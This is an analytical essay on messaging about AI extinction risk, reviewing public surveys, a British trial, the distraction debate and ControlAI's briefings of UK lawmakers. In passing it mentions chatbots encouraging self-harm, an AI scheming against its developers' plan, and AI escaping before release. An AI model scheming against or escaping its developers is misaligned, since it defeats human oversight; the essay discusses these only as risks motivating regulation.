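In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations made that comparison. They surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make respondents most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 MaxDiff questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages.

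Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People tended to reject the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, the last of which scored lowest.

Each message appeared on about 3,500 screens (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18), so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between top and bottom. The choice of messages is a bigger worry, because each theme had only three. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the result for the whole theme. Without it, people picked the mental health messages as best about as often as worst. A weak message might also have lowered the result for existential risk.

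Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. These results are less uniform than the abstract's claim that it did worst "across all demographics".

Trippenbach and colleagues recorded what people found compelling but did not check whether anyone signed or wrote anything. There is reason to doubt the winning theme, jobs, because participants in their focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test also compared themes, not policies, so someone who chose a message about jobs might want a retraining scheme and no limits on AI. Finally, an average can hide a small group who put extinction first every time, and they may matter more than everyone else to a campaign that needs a few thousand committed volunteers.

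### A British trial with a different winner

Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments in a randomised trial with 3,467 people. Its staff describe the results in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). Arguments about AI's effect on the environment were most strongly linked to willingness to act. Job loss ranked much lower, and extinction came last. Anger was more closely associated with action than fear was.

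*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, adds that the participants were British and reports how the arguments scored on an index of willingness to act: environmental harm 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, so this trial came closer to measuring action than the American survey did. However, the index does not show how many more signatures one argument produced than another. If Social Change Lab divided people evenly, about 300 read each argument, and comparing groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more in the share who sign. The gap between the top and bottom arguments is probably real, but arguments ranked next to each other could easily be in the wrong order.

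Extinction came last in both studies, but a different message came first in each. The American survey had no environmental theme, so the environment could not have come first there. The countries and methods differed too. A campaigner who replaced "extinction" with "jobs" because of the first study would have chosen a message that ranked near the middle in the second.

Data centres may do well because people can act against them locally. Each one needs a planning application, a zoning decision and a water permit, as Waging Nonviolence points out, and local officials can say no. In 2021, Meta proposed a 200-megawatt data centre outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people. The council approved it, but residents then elected a council majority opposed to the project, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed, and by July 2022 the company had given up. Councils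 have no comparable decision to make about human extinction. This fits Witte's theory that people act on a threat when they believe a remedy will work and think they can carry it out.

The technology founder's essay compares PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, with a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while the petition collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But the numbers aren't comparable, because signing a petition takes a minute and attending a protest can take a day. Social Change Lab itself warned, in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages which work in an experiment may not mobilise anyone outside it.

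### Why extinction scores badly

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score psychologically. People avoid thinking about their own death, and according to terror management theory, reminders of it make them cling to their existing beliefs. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage more easily with information they can relate to themselves, and no one has experienced extinction by AI.

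All this comes from research on other subjects. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these effects occur with messages about AI, and their own results only partly fit the explanation.

Weapons of mass destruction outscored inequality and mental health, though they should have done badly too if people shut out messages about death. The paper's main example of a subject that gripped the public is also a death, the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine after long conversations with a chatbot. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped when the story broke in August 2025, and searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose with them. Terror management theory concerns a person's own death, so this example may not contradict it. But the theory also suggests that people will reject extinction warnings, and in most of the studies described earlier,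 estimates of the risk rose.

It is also unclear whether years of warnings have put people off. According to the technology founder's essay, Seismic found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Seismic's survey, but say concern held steady at around 60%. Campaigners would do well to check which questions the pollsters asked before repeating either figure.

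Poor understanding of exponential growth might explain why some readers dismiss *AI 2027*, but it doesn't explain why jobs came first in the survey, since the claim that AI will take most people's jobs also depends on rapid progress.

The lack of a personal connection is a better explanation, but people over 65 were among the most responsive to messages about jobs, even though many of them must have retired. People without children ranked the messages about children second. Both groups seem to have responded to harm to someone they could picture, not necessarily themselves.

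A simpler possibility is that people think extinction is unlikely. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, rated existential harms as much less likely within ten years than nearer harms, and rated AI as less capable of causing existential harms. Someone who expects job loss but not extinction will find a warning about jobs more compelling, whatever she feels about death.

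These explanations call for different messages. If extinction frightens people so much that they avoid the subject, a campaigner should soften it or save it for later. If they don't believe it, she should give them better evidence, and if they believe it but feel helpless, she should tell them what to ask for. The focus groups run by Engagious suggest that the problem is disbelief, because the Hugging Face story that persuaded conservatives was no less frightening than the warnings that had not.

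### Whether extinction warnings distract from nearer harms

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that AI companies are "saying 'look over here'" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

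If extinction warnings distract the public, people who have just read one should care less about nearer harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, nearer harms or benefits of AI, or to read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in tone.

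The table shows how the existential risk headlines changed people's ratings compared with reading nothing. The first test of each question ran in February or May 2024, and the repeat ran in June with 4,800 Americans. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses.

| Rating | First test | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
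| AI's capability to cause nearer harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of nearer harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of nearer harms if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Distraction would appear as negative numbers in the last three rows. The only negative number is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of nearer harms, which narrowly missed statistical significance. In the larger repeat, the change was slightly positive. Judging by the published *p*-value, that result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. If anything, reading about extinction made people think AI slightly more capable of causing nearer harms as well.

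Hoes had no obvious wish to defend extinction messages. She announced the result by saying that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the finding but objected to that phrase.

The experiments address only part of the charge, however. Someone taking a survey can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but a legislative committee with limited time has to choose, and so does an editor with one front page. In 2025 California's legislature acted on both, passing SB 53 on catastrophic risk and a separate law on companion chatbots in the same session. The two can therefore coexist, but we can't know what the legislature would have done about nearer harms if nobody had mentioned catastrophe.

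### Whether extinction talk serves the industry

The accusation that companies spread extinction warnings on purpose is about motive, so surveys of the public can't test it. Kayser-Bril argues from the executives' behaviour, noting that Elon Musk and others called for a pause in March 2023 and none of them paused. Kayser-Bril also says Musk used the same trick in 2013, when he promoted an imaginary transport system called the hyperloop to derail plans for high-speed rail in California.

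Failing to pause is weak evidence of bad faith. An executive who feared AI but expected rivals to carry on might do the same, and some have given that as their reason for building it. Kayser-Bril observes that the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors. He uses this to show how unusual the AI companies' strategy is, but it equally suggests that warning people about your own product is normally bad for business. Anyone making the accusation therefore needs to explain why AI would be different. Bender offers an explanation when she describes the warnings as part of a pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power, since saying that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful.

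When the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked AI researchers what worried them most, about 3% named existential risk, and the share was the same in universities and in industry. If the worry were mainly a company line, we might expect industry researchers to name it more often, so the survey offers a little evidence against that accusation. But the accusation is about executives, and the researchers don't necessarily share their employers' interests.

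A warning can be sincere and true and still be useful to a company, but campaigners can choose which policy to attach to it. Ursula von der Leyen followed her warning with praise for voluntary rules. A warning that ends with a demand for binding limits on the companies is much less useful to them.

### Common ground and bait

Suppose the campaigner mainly fears extinction, but surveys show that messages about jobs or water work better. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, says he respects people who sincerely worry about extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. In his view, the extinction argument has failed, and its supporters are now moving on to warfare, the environment, jobs and children.

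Ng wants to stop American states from limiting AI development, so he has a reason to discredit the people campaigning for limits. But someone who supports those limits could share his complaint. He says he considers whether a group holds a consistent position or promotes whatever concern might sway the public at the moment, and a voter could reasonably do the same.

Leading with nearer harms can be candid for one speaker and misleading for another. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, wants people to see AI as something "affecting people's material lives", according to its *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*. It leads with those harms because they are what it cares about.

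Someone who mainly fears extinction has common ground with people worried about a nearer harm if she would still want to fix that harm even if superintelligence were impossible. She is using the harm as bait if she raises it only to recruit them to a cause she hasn't mentioned.

A dispute in Uruguay shows how a campaign can lose allies if it uses a nearer harm to recruit them to a different cause. In 2022 campaigners went to court to find out what Google planned to build there, and learned that the cooling system would use two million gallons of drinking water a day. Google eventually made the project smaller, dropped water cooling and went ahead. People who had objected because of the water had won much of what they wanted. Anyone who had joined them to slow AI down would then have lost those allies or needed a new objection, and the allies might have questioned that person's motives.

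Using a nearer harm as bait also makes errors more likely. Ng says the public already greatly overestimates the environmental harm of data centres. He gives no figures, but a campaigner who chose data centres for their score on an index has little incentive to check whether Ng is right.

She can avoid much of this by choosing a nearer harm that has the same cause as the one she fears. Job loss is a step in Chin's pathway to a gradual loss of control, so someone who worries about that pathway can begin with jobs and go on to extinction: "Companies want to build AI that can do your job. They also want it to do the jobs of the people who run companies and armies, and nobody knows how we'd stay in charge of it. I think it could kill us all, and that's what worries me most." A chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself would also work as an opening, because it shows that developers can't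 fully control what they have made. Water use would be a poorer choice because it has no particular connection to losing control of AI.

PauseAI used this approach when it protested that Google DeepMind had broken commitments made at an international summit in Seoul. The broken promises were current and easy to explain, but the placards, speeches and a comic sketch all gave extinction as a main reason to care about them.

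### Whether concern about one harm carries over to another

Leading with nearer harms helps reduce the risk of extinction only if people go on to support rules against that risk, or if rules written for the nearer harms also reduce it.

One PauseAI organiser first assumed that people who opposed AI for other reasons would later come to share the concern about extinction, just as people who become vegan for environmental reasons often come to share the moral concerns. PauseAI persuaded the administrators of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share its material, but got no response. Media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. After about a year, the organiser decided that the group should lead with extinction in everything it did. This is one person's experience, and nobody offered the same artists a message about extinction for comparison,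 but it is one of the few times anyone has tried this approach.

Engagious built its focus group scripts on a similar assumption. The speaker would begin with current problems, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. In the first round, conservatives still found catastrophe implausible after hearing about current problems. Engagious had not expected to need a real incident, and added the Hugging Face attack only because details of it emerged between the two rounds.

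Concern may not need to carry over if people like the rules themselves. Whatever their fears, Engagious's participants supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of worrying incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies and tighter controls on chip exports.

Trippenbach and colleagues mainly argue that rules prompted by nearer harms could later help with catastrophic risks. They say outrage over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to the way worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental agenda, though they call the comparison a heuristic and not a prediction. They also warn that a campaign about nearer harms could end with only age limits on chatbots.

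*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a British precedent. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, her father campaigned about the harmful posts Instagram's algorithm had shown her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The Online Safety Act that followed went well beyond children and self-harm, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. By the essay's own account, the step from rules like these to rules for the most advanced AI is its least proven claim. Its example is also a campaign that succeeded, whereas years of mass protest over school shootings in the United States have not produced the gun laws campaigners wanted.

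How far a rule carries over depends on what it requires:

| Rule | What it does about a nearer harm | What it could do about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits on companion chatbots | Keeps children away from them | Almost nothing |
| Testing before release | Catches chatbots that encourage self-harm | Helps if testers also look for dangerous abilities, but not if the AI escapes before release |
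| Compulsory incident reports | Shows how often products hurt people | Reveals early escapes and attacks by AI agents |
| A local ban on data centres | Protects water and power supplies | Slows AI only if companies can't build elsewhere |

None of these rules would stop a company from building superintelligence. People who think better testing and reporting would greatly reduce the danger have good reason to join a campaign about children and chatbots. The campaign would do much less for those who agree with Soares that only a halt would help, unless it also persuaded others to want a halt.

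An experiment could test whether concern about job loss carries over to extinction. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about job loss, extinction, both, or an unrelated topic such as gardening, then ask separately about their support for a retraining scheme and for a ban on superintelligence. If people who read only about job loss support the ban more than those who read about gardening, their concern has carried over. If they show more support only for the retraining scheme, a campaign that leads with jobs is building support for retraining but not for the ban.

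## Speaking to lawmakers

A campaign aimed at voters has to reach millions of people, but only a few hundred legislators vote on a national AI law, and a campaigner can meet many of them in person. Legislators also have to publicly defend whatever they agree to, so they may respond to a message differently from voters.

### An experiment with 7,300 legislative offices

The largest experiment on how lawmakers respond to messages about AI took place in late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the experiment, in which the researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six emails at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI for state legislators. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the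 control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Three emails framed AI as a matter of economic and technological competition, and three as a matter of ethics. One story was about rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff report that the two framings did equally well in both parties.

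These are relative increases. If 10% of the control offices had engaged, 12.8% of the offices sent expert information and 13.4% of those sent stories would have engaged. With about 2,400 offices in each group, the experiment could then have reliably detected only differences of about 2.7 percentage points or more. The gap between stories and expert information would be 0.6 points, so the experiment doesn't show that stories work better than facts.

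A click is also a very early sign of interest. The control emails linked to an organisation's website, while the others offered something to read about AI, so part of the increase may only reflect that legislative staff would rather read about AI than about a think tank. Campaigners can conclude that a true story about one person gets a legislator's attention about as well as a fact sheet does. The experiment didn't test messages about extinction, so they can't tell from it whether the word "extinction" would have made offices more or less likely to click.

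It may help if the story is the sender's own. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials in which researchers emailed legislators fact sheets about substance use. In the first two, legislators clicked on the fact sheet significantly more often when the sender described a personal experience of the problem or a personal reason for studying it. Someone who has resigned from an AI company over safety could write an email like that, but most campaigners could only explain how they became worried.

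Legislatures with more staff and money engaged more with Schiff and Schiff's emails, although those with less probably needed the information more. Attention was scarce in all of them. In a follow-up, the researchers invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey about AI, but only 129 offices, about 2%, took part (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, *How New Issues Become Polarized*).

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

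ControlAI, the campaign group that follows Alfour's plan of telling politicians directly about extinction, started briefing British lawmakers in the autumn of 2024, with no contacts in Parliament. Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, had held more than 150 meetings by February 2026, of which 140 were first briefings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she reports that 42% of the sample were MPs (members of the House of Commons), 35% were peers (members of the House of Lords), and 22% came from the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

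At each briefing, ControlAI asked the lawmaker to sign a short public statement whose first sentence contains the word "extinction". García Martínez and her colleagues had shown a draft to some MPs and staffers, who all said nobody would sign it. She admits she sometimes believed them. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, including a former minister for AI.

The first few signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters had no colleagues to point to. ControlAI then grew steadily from about 10 supporters to between 40 and 50, roughly in proportion to the number of briefings. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues and the campaign spread faster. By July 2026 Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, was leading the effort through ControlAI, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security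 threat?*

García Martínez's explanation for the faster growth is plausible, but she also mentions two other causes. AI tools had started producing sexualised deepfakes on a large scale, which made some lawmakers doubt that existing law was adequate, and AI was visibly improving. A group asking lawmakers to sign a milder statement over the same months might also have found it increasingly easy to get signatures.

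### What the lawmakers signed

The statement first reports a warning by Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". It then praises specialised AI for science and medicine but says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it asks the British government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

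Only the first part mentions extinction, and it reports what experts said in 2023. An MP who thought extinction from AI was impossible could therefore sign without saying anything false. The signatories' own strongest claim is that superintelligence would compromise security, which could mean anything from large cyberattacks to human extinction. The request is also mild for a group that wants to ban superintelligence, since the government had already promised to regulate.

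Descriptions of the campaign sometimes blur this distinction. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, describes a coalition of lawmakers "recognizing superintelligence as a national security threat", which is accurate. In an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author describe the same text as recognising an extinction risk, which goes further than the text. Most people who sign something that opens with extinction probably take the idea seriously, but the signature alone doesn't prove it.

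García Martínez cited experts deliberately. Her earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, compares two ways of opening a meeting. If she says "AI poses an extinction risk," the lawmaker asks how, and she has to defend an astonishing claim as a stranger with no scientific authority. If she hands over the 2023 statement with its list of signatories, the lawmaker reads the names, sometimes remarks that even Bill Gates is there, and wants to know why these people are worried. She then explains how developers make AI and why they can't fully control it.

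Citing warnings from AI experts did badly in two tests on the American public. Conservatives in Engagious's first focus groups were unmoved by warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, and the argument from expert opinion came last in the AI Impacts survey at raising people's estimates of the risk. Such warnings are more useful to a lawmaker because she may have to explain her signature to a journalist or a constituent, and "the people who build it say so" is a safe answer even if she has forgotten the other arguments. She also has most of an hour to ask questions, while the survey participants read one short argument.

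The staffers' prediction was wrong, but that doesn't settle the dispute between candour and restraint, because ControlAI's statement contains some of both. It uses the word "extinction", which the staffers feared, but politicians can sign it without predicting extinction themselves. ControlAI never offered a random half of the lawmakers a version without the first sentence, so nobody knows whether the word attracted signatures, put some people off or made no difference.

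ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany is bolder than the British version. It says experts have warned that AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war", and it calls for a prohibition. This repeats a mistake in the Center for AI Safety's press release, which compared the size of the two risks when the 2023 statement had compared only their priority. A lawmaker who looks up the 2023 statement will notice the difference, so the British version is safer to sign.

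### Reading the sign-up rate

In May 2025, García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed. A year later, lgonza and the co-author put the rate at 48.5%. They counted only politicians who did not already support the campaign before the meeting, and they excluded anyone who signed without a meeting.

The 48.5% figure implies that many signatures came from outside the briefings. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by May 2026. Even if every one had been a first meeting with someone who had not yet signed, the expected number of signatures would be

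0.485 × 160 ≈ 78

The other 47 or so of the 125 signatories may have signed in response to an email or because a colleague had. lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. Some signatories have therefore probably never heard the full argument.

The rate also applies only to lawmakers who agreed to a meeting. Those who spend 45 minutes hearing about the dangers of AI are likely to be more receptive than those who ignore five emails. About 46 of the 125 signatories are MPs, which is 7% of the House of Commons, and the rate would probably fall if ControlAI briefed the other 93%. The rise from one in three to about one in two is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The briefings may have improved, but supporters may also have introduced ControlAI to friendlier lawmakers.

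García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are almost always polite and will not tell visitors that their arguments are stupid. She therefore ignores compliments and counts actions, such as publicly signing the statement, introducing a colleague or sponsoring an event in Parliament.

Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes how the political scientist Adam Zelizer ran a controlled test of briefings while working for a caucus in a southern US state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random. He could then compare support for a bill among legislators he had briefed on it with support among those he had briefed on other bills. Everyone in the comparison had agreed to meet him, so willingness to take a meeting could not explain the difference.

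ControlAI could copy this by giving half of the lawmakers who accept a meeting an early date and half a later one, then counting what both groups say in Parliament in the meantime. It would be harder to test the word "extinction" by giving lawmakers different statements, because colleagues compare notes. The sample would also be small. With 70 lawmakers in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap in sign-up rates of about

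1.4 × √(1/70 + 1/70) ≈ 0.24

or 24 percentage points.

### Comparison with other British campaigns

The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that its speed in recruiting parliamentarians was "at or near the top". It also recommends that donors give ControlAI more money. lgonza and the co-author declare a conflict of interest because they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on the draft.

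Several of the eight comparisons are of little use. Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, but neither was recruiting parliamentarians. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counts more than 375 parliamentarians in the groups it supports, but that took 40 years. The table covers the four campaigns that asked MPs to put their names to something, with monthly rates calculated from the evaluation's figures.

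| Campaign | Lawmakers | Months | Lawmakers per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (from 2024) | 125, about 46 of them MPs | 16 | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU (from 2011) | 87 MPs | 12 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law (from 2005) | 412 MPs | 42 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill (from 2020) | 246, of them 192 MPs | 66 | 3.7 | 2.9 |

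ControlAI comes second if we count all lawmakers, but falls well behind two of the others if we count only MPs, who decide whether a government's bill passes. The evaluation measures ControlAI's rate from December 2024, but García Martínez says that briefings began that September. Counting from September would lower the rate for all lawmakers from 7.8 to about 6.

In ControlAI's favour, it started with much less than the Big Ask or the People's Pledge. The Big Ask had about 200,000 letter-writers and more than 100 organisations behind it, and MPs only had to sign a parliamentary motion, which is a small commitment. The People's Pledge began when 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed it within ten days. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator worldwide, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI, and about three of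 its staff worked on Parliament. Nothing in the comparison suggests that the word "extinction" made recruitment unusually slow, which is surprising regardless of who reports it.

### From signatures to law

The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. By the end of November 2026, ControlAI's campaign had produced debates, an amendment and a bill, but no law.

In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. In March a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, written with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The amendment defines an emergency by large-scale harm to infrastructure, national security or human life, so MPs could vote for the power, and a minister could use it against a catastrophic risk, without claiming that anyone faced extinction.

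In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development of superintelligence, restrict the steps leading to it, and begin negotiations on an international agreement (MLex, 2026, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*). The government did not propose the bill, and Parliament very rarely has time to pass private member's bills like this one (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

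Some lawmakers who signed the original statement may have wanted regulation without a ban. They could reasonably feel misled if nobody had told them that ControlAI's goal was a ban. ControlAI's staff say they brief lawmakers "without mincing words". That would avoid the problem if they mention the goal before asking for a signature.

Burnham himself moved closer to the campaign's language. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human direction. He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, as Self (2026) reports in *Burnham*. That goal for an international agreement does not settle whether Britain would ban anything.

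ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers, the MPs and peers who hold no government post, but ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, official records show at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one between a minister and ControlAI. According to the evaluation, meeting companies is part of a minister's job and the two figures are not directly comparable. But the gap helps explain why support among backbenchers has had little effect on government policy.

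### How to brief a lawmaker

García Martínez's advice comes from experience, and nobody has tested it in an experiment. Much of it is about how to get meetings and use them. She emails lawmakers who have shown no interest in AI, keeps following up, and ends each meeting by asking which colleague she should see next. British MPs usually have three to five staff, most of them busy with constituents' problems, so a briefing may be the only research on AI that their office gets.

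She gives every party the same message. She had expected meetings with Conservative and Labour politicians to feel different, but found that a lawmaker's background mattered more than party, such as a degree in computer science, work on environmental problems or a child who works in technology. A briefer who changes her argument to suit each party will lose everyone's trust when they compare what she told them. Her rule is "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." She can still use different examples with different people to support the same claim.

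Lawmakers also have to be able to repeat the argument. García Martínez avoids terms such as "AGI" and "frontier systems" and relies on a few memorable lines, including "AI is grown, not built." She then briefly explains how developers train AI and why they don't understand the result, citing Amodei's podcast remark that researchers now "maybe" understand 3% of how these systems work. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* probably got its 3% from this remark. The figure was an offhand guess, so anyone who repeats it should keep the "maybe".

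She has met the same objections many times:

| Lawmaker's objection | García Martínez's reply |
|---|---|
| The heads of AI companies are only attracting investors. | Independent scientists agree with them, and some employees risked losing millions of dollars in shares to speak out. |
| A company's board would stop anything too dangerous. | Do boards always prevent harm? |
| We can't even get videos of suicides off the internet. | That is why we should act before the technology is released. |
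| A machine would have to be conscious or evil to scheme. | It only has to work out that its developers' plan doesn't serve its goals. |

The third reply is the weakest because the lawmaker doubts that governments can enforce rules on technology companies, and acting earlier doesn't help if they can't. She needs to hear how someone would enforce a ban, for example by tracking the chips that the most advanced AI requires.

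Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian stopped García Martínez and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez has since mentioned concrete steps early in her meetings. This fits Witte's theory that frightened people turn away from a danger if they think they can't do anything about it. A backbencher can sign a statement, put a question to a minister or support an amendment.

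The briefer should also decide in advance what she is willing to give up. García Martínez advises against losing a whole policy over a minor detail. Someone who wants a price on carbon, for instance, can accept either a tax or tradable permits if both would work. A ban on superintelligence could still work after a compromise over which agency enforces it, but would be useless if it exempted the largest companies.

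Her advice about feedback is the most debatable. When people criticise a message, she asks how many of them there are, and she requires more evidence to change a message she cares about deeply than to change a minor point. This served her well with the word "extinction", but it could also lead her to keep a bad message, because caring about a sentence doesn't make it clearer. It would be safer to treat the claim and the wording separately. Campaigners should give up a claim only if someone shows that it is false or unsupported, however many people dislike it, but they should change the wording as soon as a few listeners misunderstand it.

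It also matters whether the feedback is a prediction or a result. The staffers were guessing how other people would react, and political professionals in the Yale study were no better than the public at that kind of guess. Actual refusals are better evidence, but a few of them prove little. If one lawmaker in three is willing to sign, the chance that the first five all refuse is

(2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.13

A campaigner who dropped the word after five refusals could easily be abandoning a message that works. Ten refusals in a row would be a good reason to reconsider, because the chance of that happening with a message that works is only about 2%.

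When making small changes, García Martínez keeps about 80% of a briefing the same and experiments with the rest. She tries new arguments on staffers first, because they ask more questions than their bosses and openly say what they didn't understand.

### Whether most officials have heard the argument

An adviser who briefs ministers' aides and senior civil servants in Europe thinks campaigners mainly need to hold more meetings with policymakers, and that whether their message is blunt or careful is secondary. He estimates that about 2% of the policymakers he deals with know enough about the danger to have an opinion. Another 10% have heard of it, mostly from people who dismiss it, and the remaining 88% have never discussed it.

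This could be right, given his figures. If 12% of officials have heard the argument, reaching the rest would multiply the audience by about eight. If about half of those who hear it already agree, as in ControlAI's briefings, even a perfect message could only double the number who do. The remaining officials will probably be harder to persuade, but reaching them would still gain more supporters than perfecting the message, even if they agreed at a considerably lower rate.

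Others who brief lawmakers describe similar ignorance. García Martínez found that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she met in her first months were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". She also quotes an advocate in Washington who met people in at least five congressional offices in December 2024 who were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Some of these offices belonged to members of the Judiciary Committee. Two months later, a member of Congress didn't know that people can't simply look inside a language model to see how it works, and in April 2025 the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is.

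These stories come from people who want donors to pay for more briefings, but a survey by independent researchers supports their account. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked elected officials in American counties, cities and townships whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI. 52% said no and 30% said yes. The officials' support for regulating AI also rose from 56% in the spring of 2022 to 74% a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Few can have had a private briefing in between, so events and news coverage can apparently inform lawmakers much faster than a handful of advocates can.

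ControlAI has also briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, asking them directly for a global prohibition. Most of the early work took the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee. The total shows that congressional offices will listen to an extinction message, but it counts briefings, not signatures, so it doesn't show how many people agreed.

Some officials have heard the argument and rejected it. Dean Ball, an American AI policy writer, left an international summit in Delhi with the impression that people in global policy circles find talking about very powerful AI slightly discrediting, and that many of them see the subject as an American obsession. An official with that view who never raised the subject would count as uninformed in the adviser's estimate. More meetings of the same kind would not help much, but a messenger with no ties to American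 companies might.

Whether officials hear the argument about existential risk also depends partly on what campaigners choose to say. In 2026 about ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. They left out every specific risk, including cyberattacks, because they feared that officials would stop reading. One think tank spent two weeks deciding whether to sign, then declined and sent its own version that named the risks. Campaigners also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI and found that about 7% raised something like loss of control and fewer than 1% discussed extinction or a comparable disaster. An official could read hundreds of these documents without seeing the argument, and one reason so few officials have heard it is that the people writing to them hold it back.

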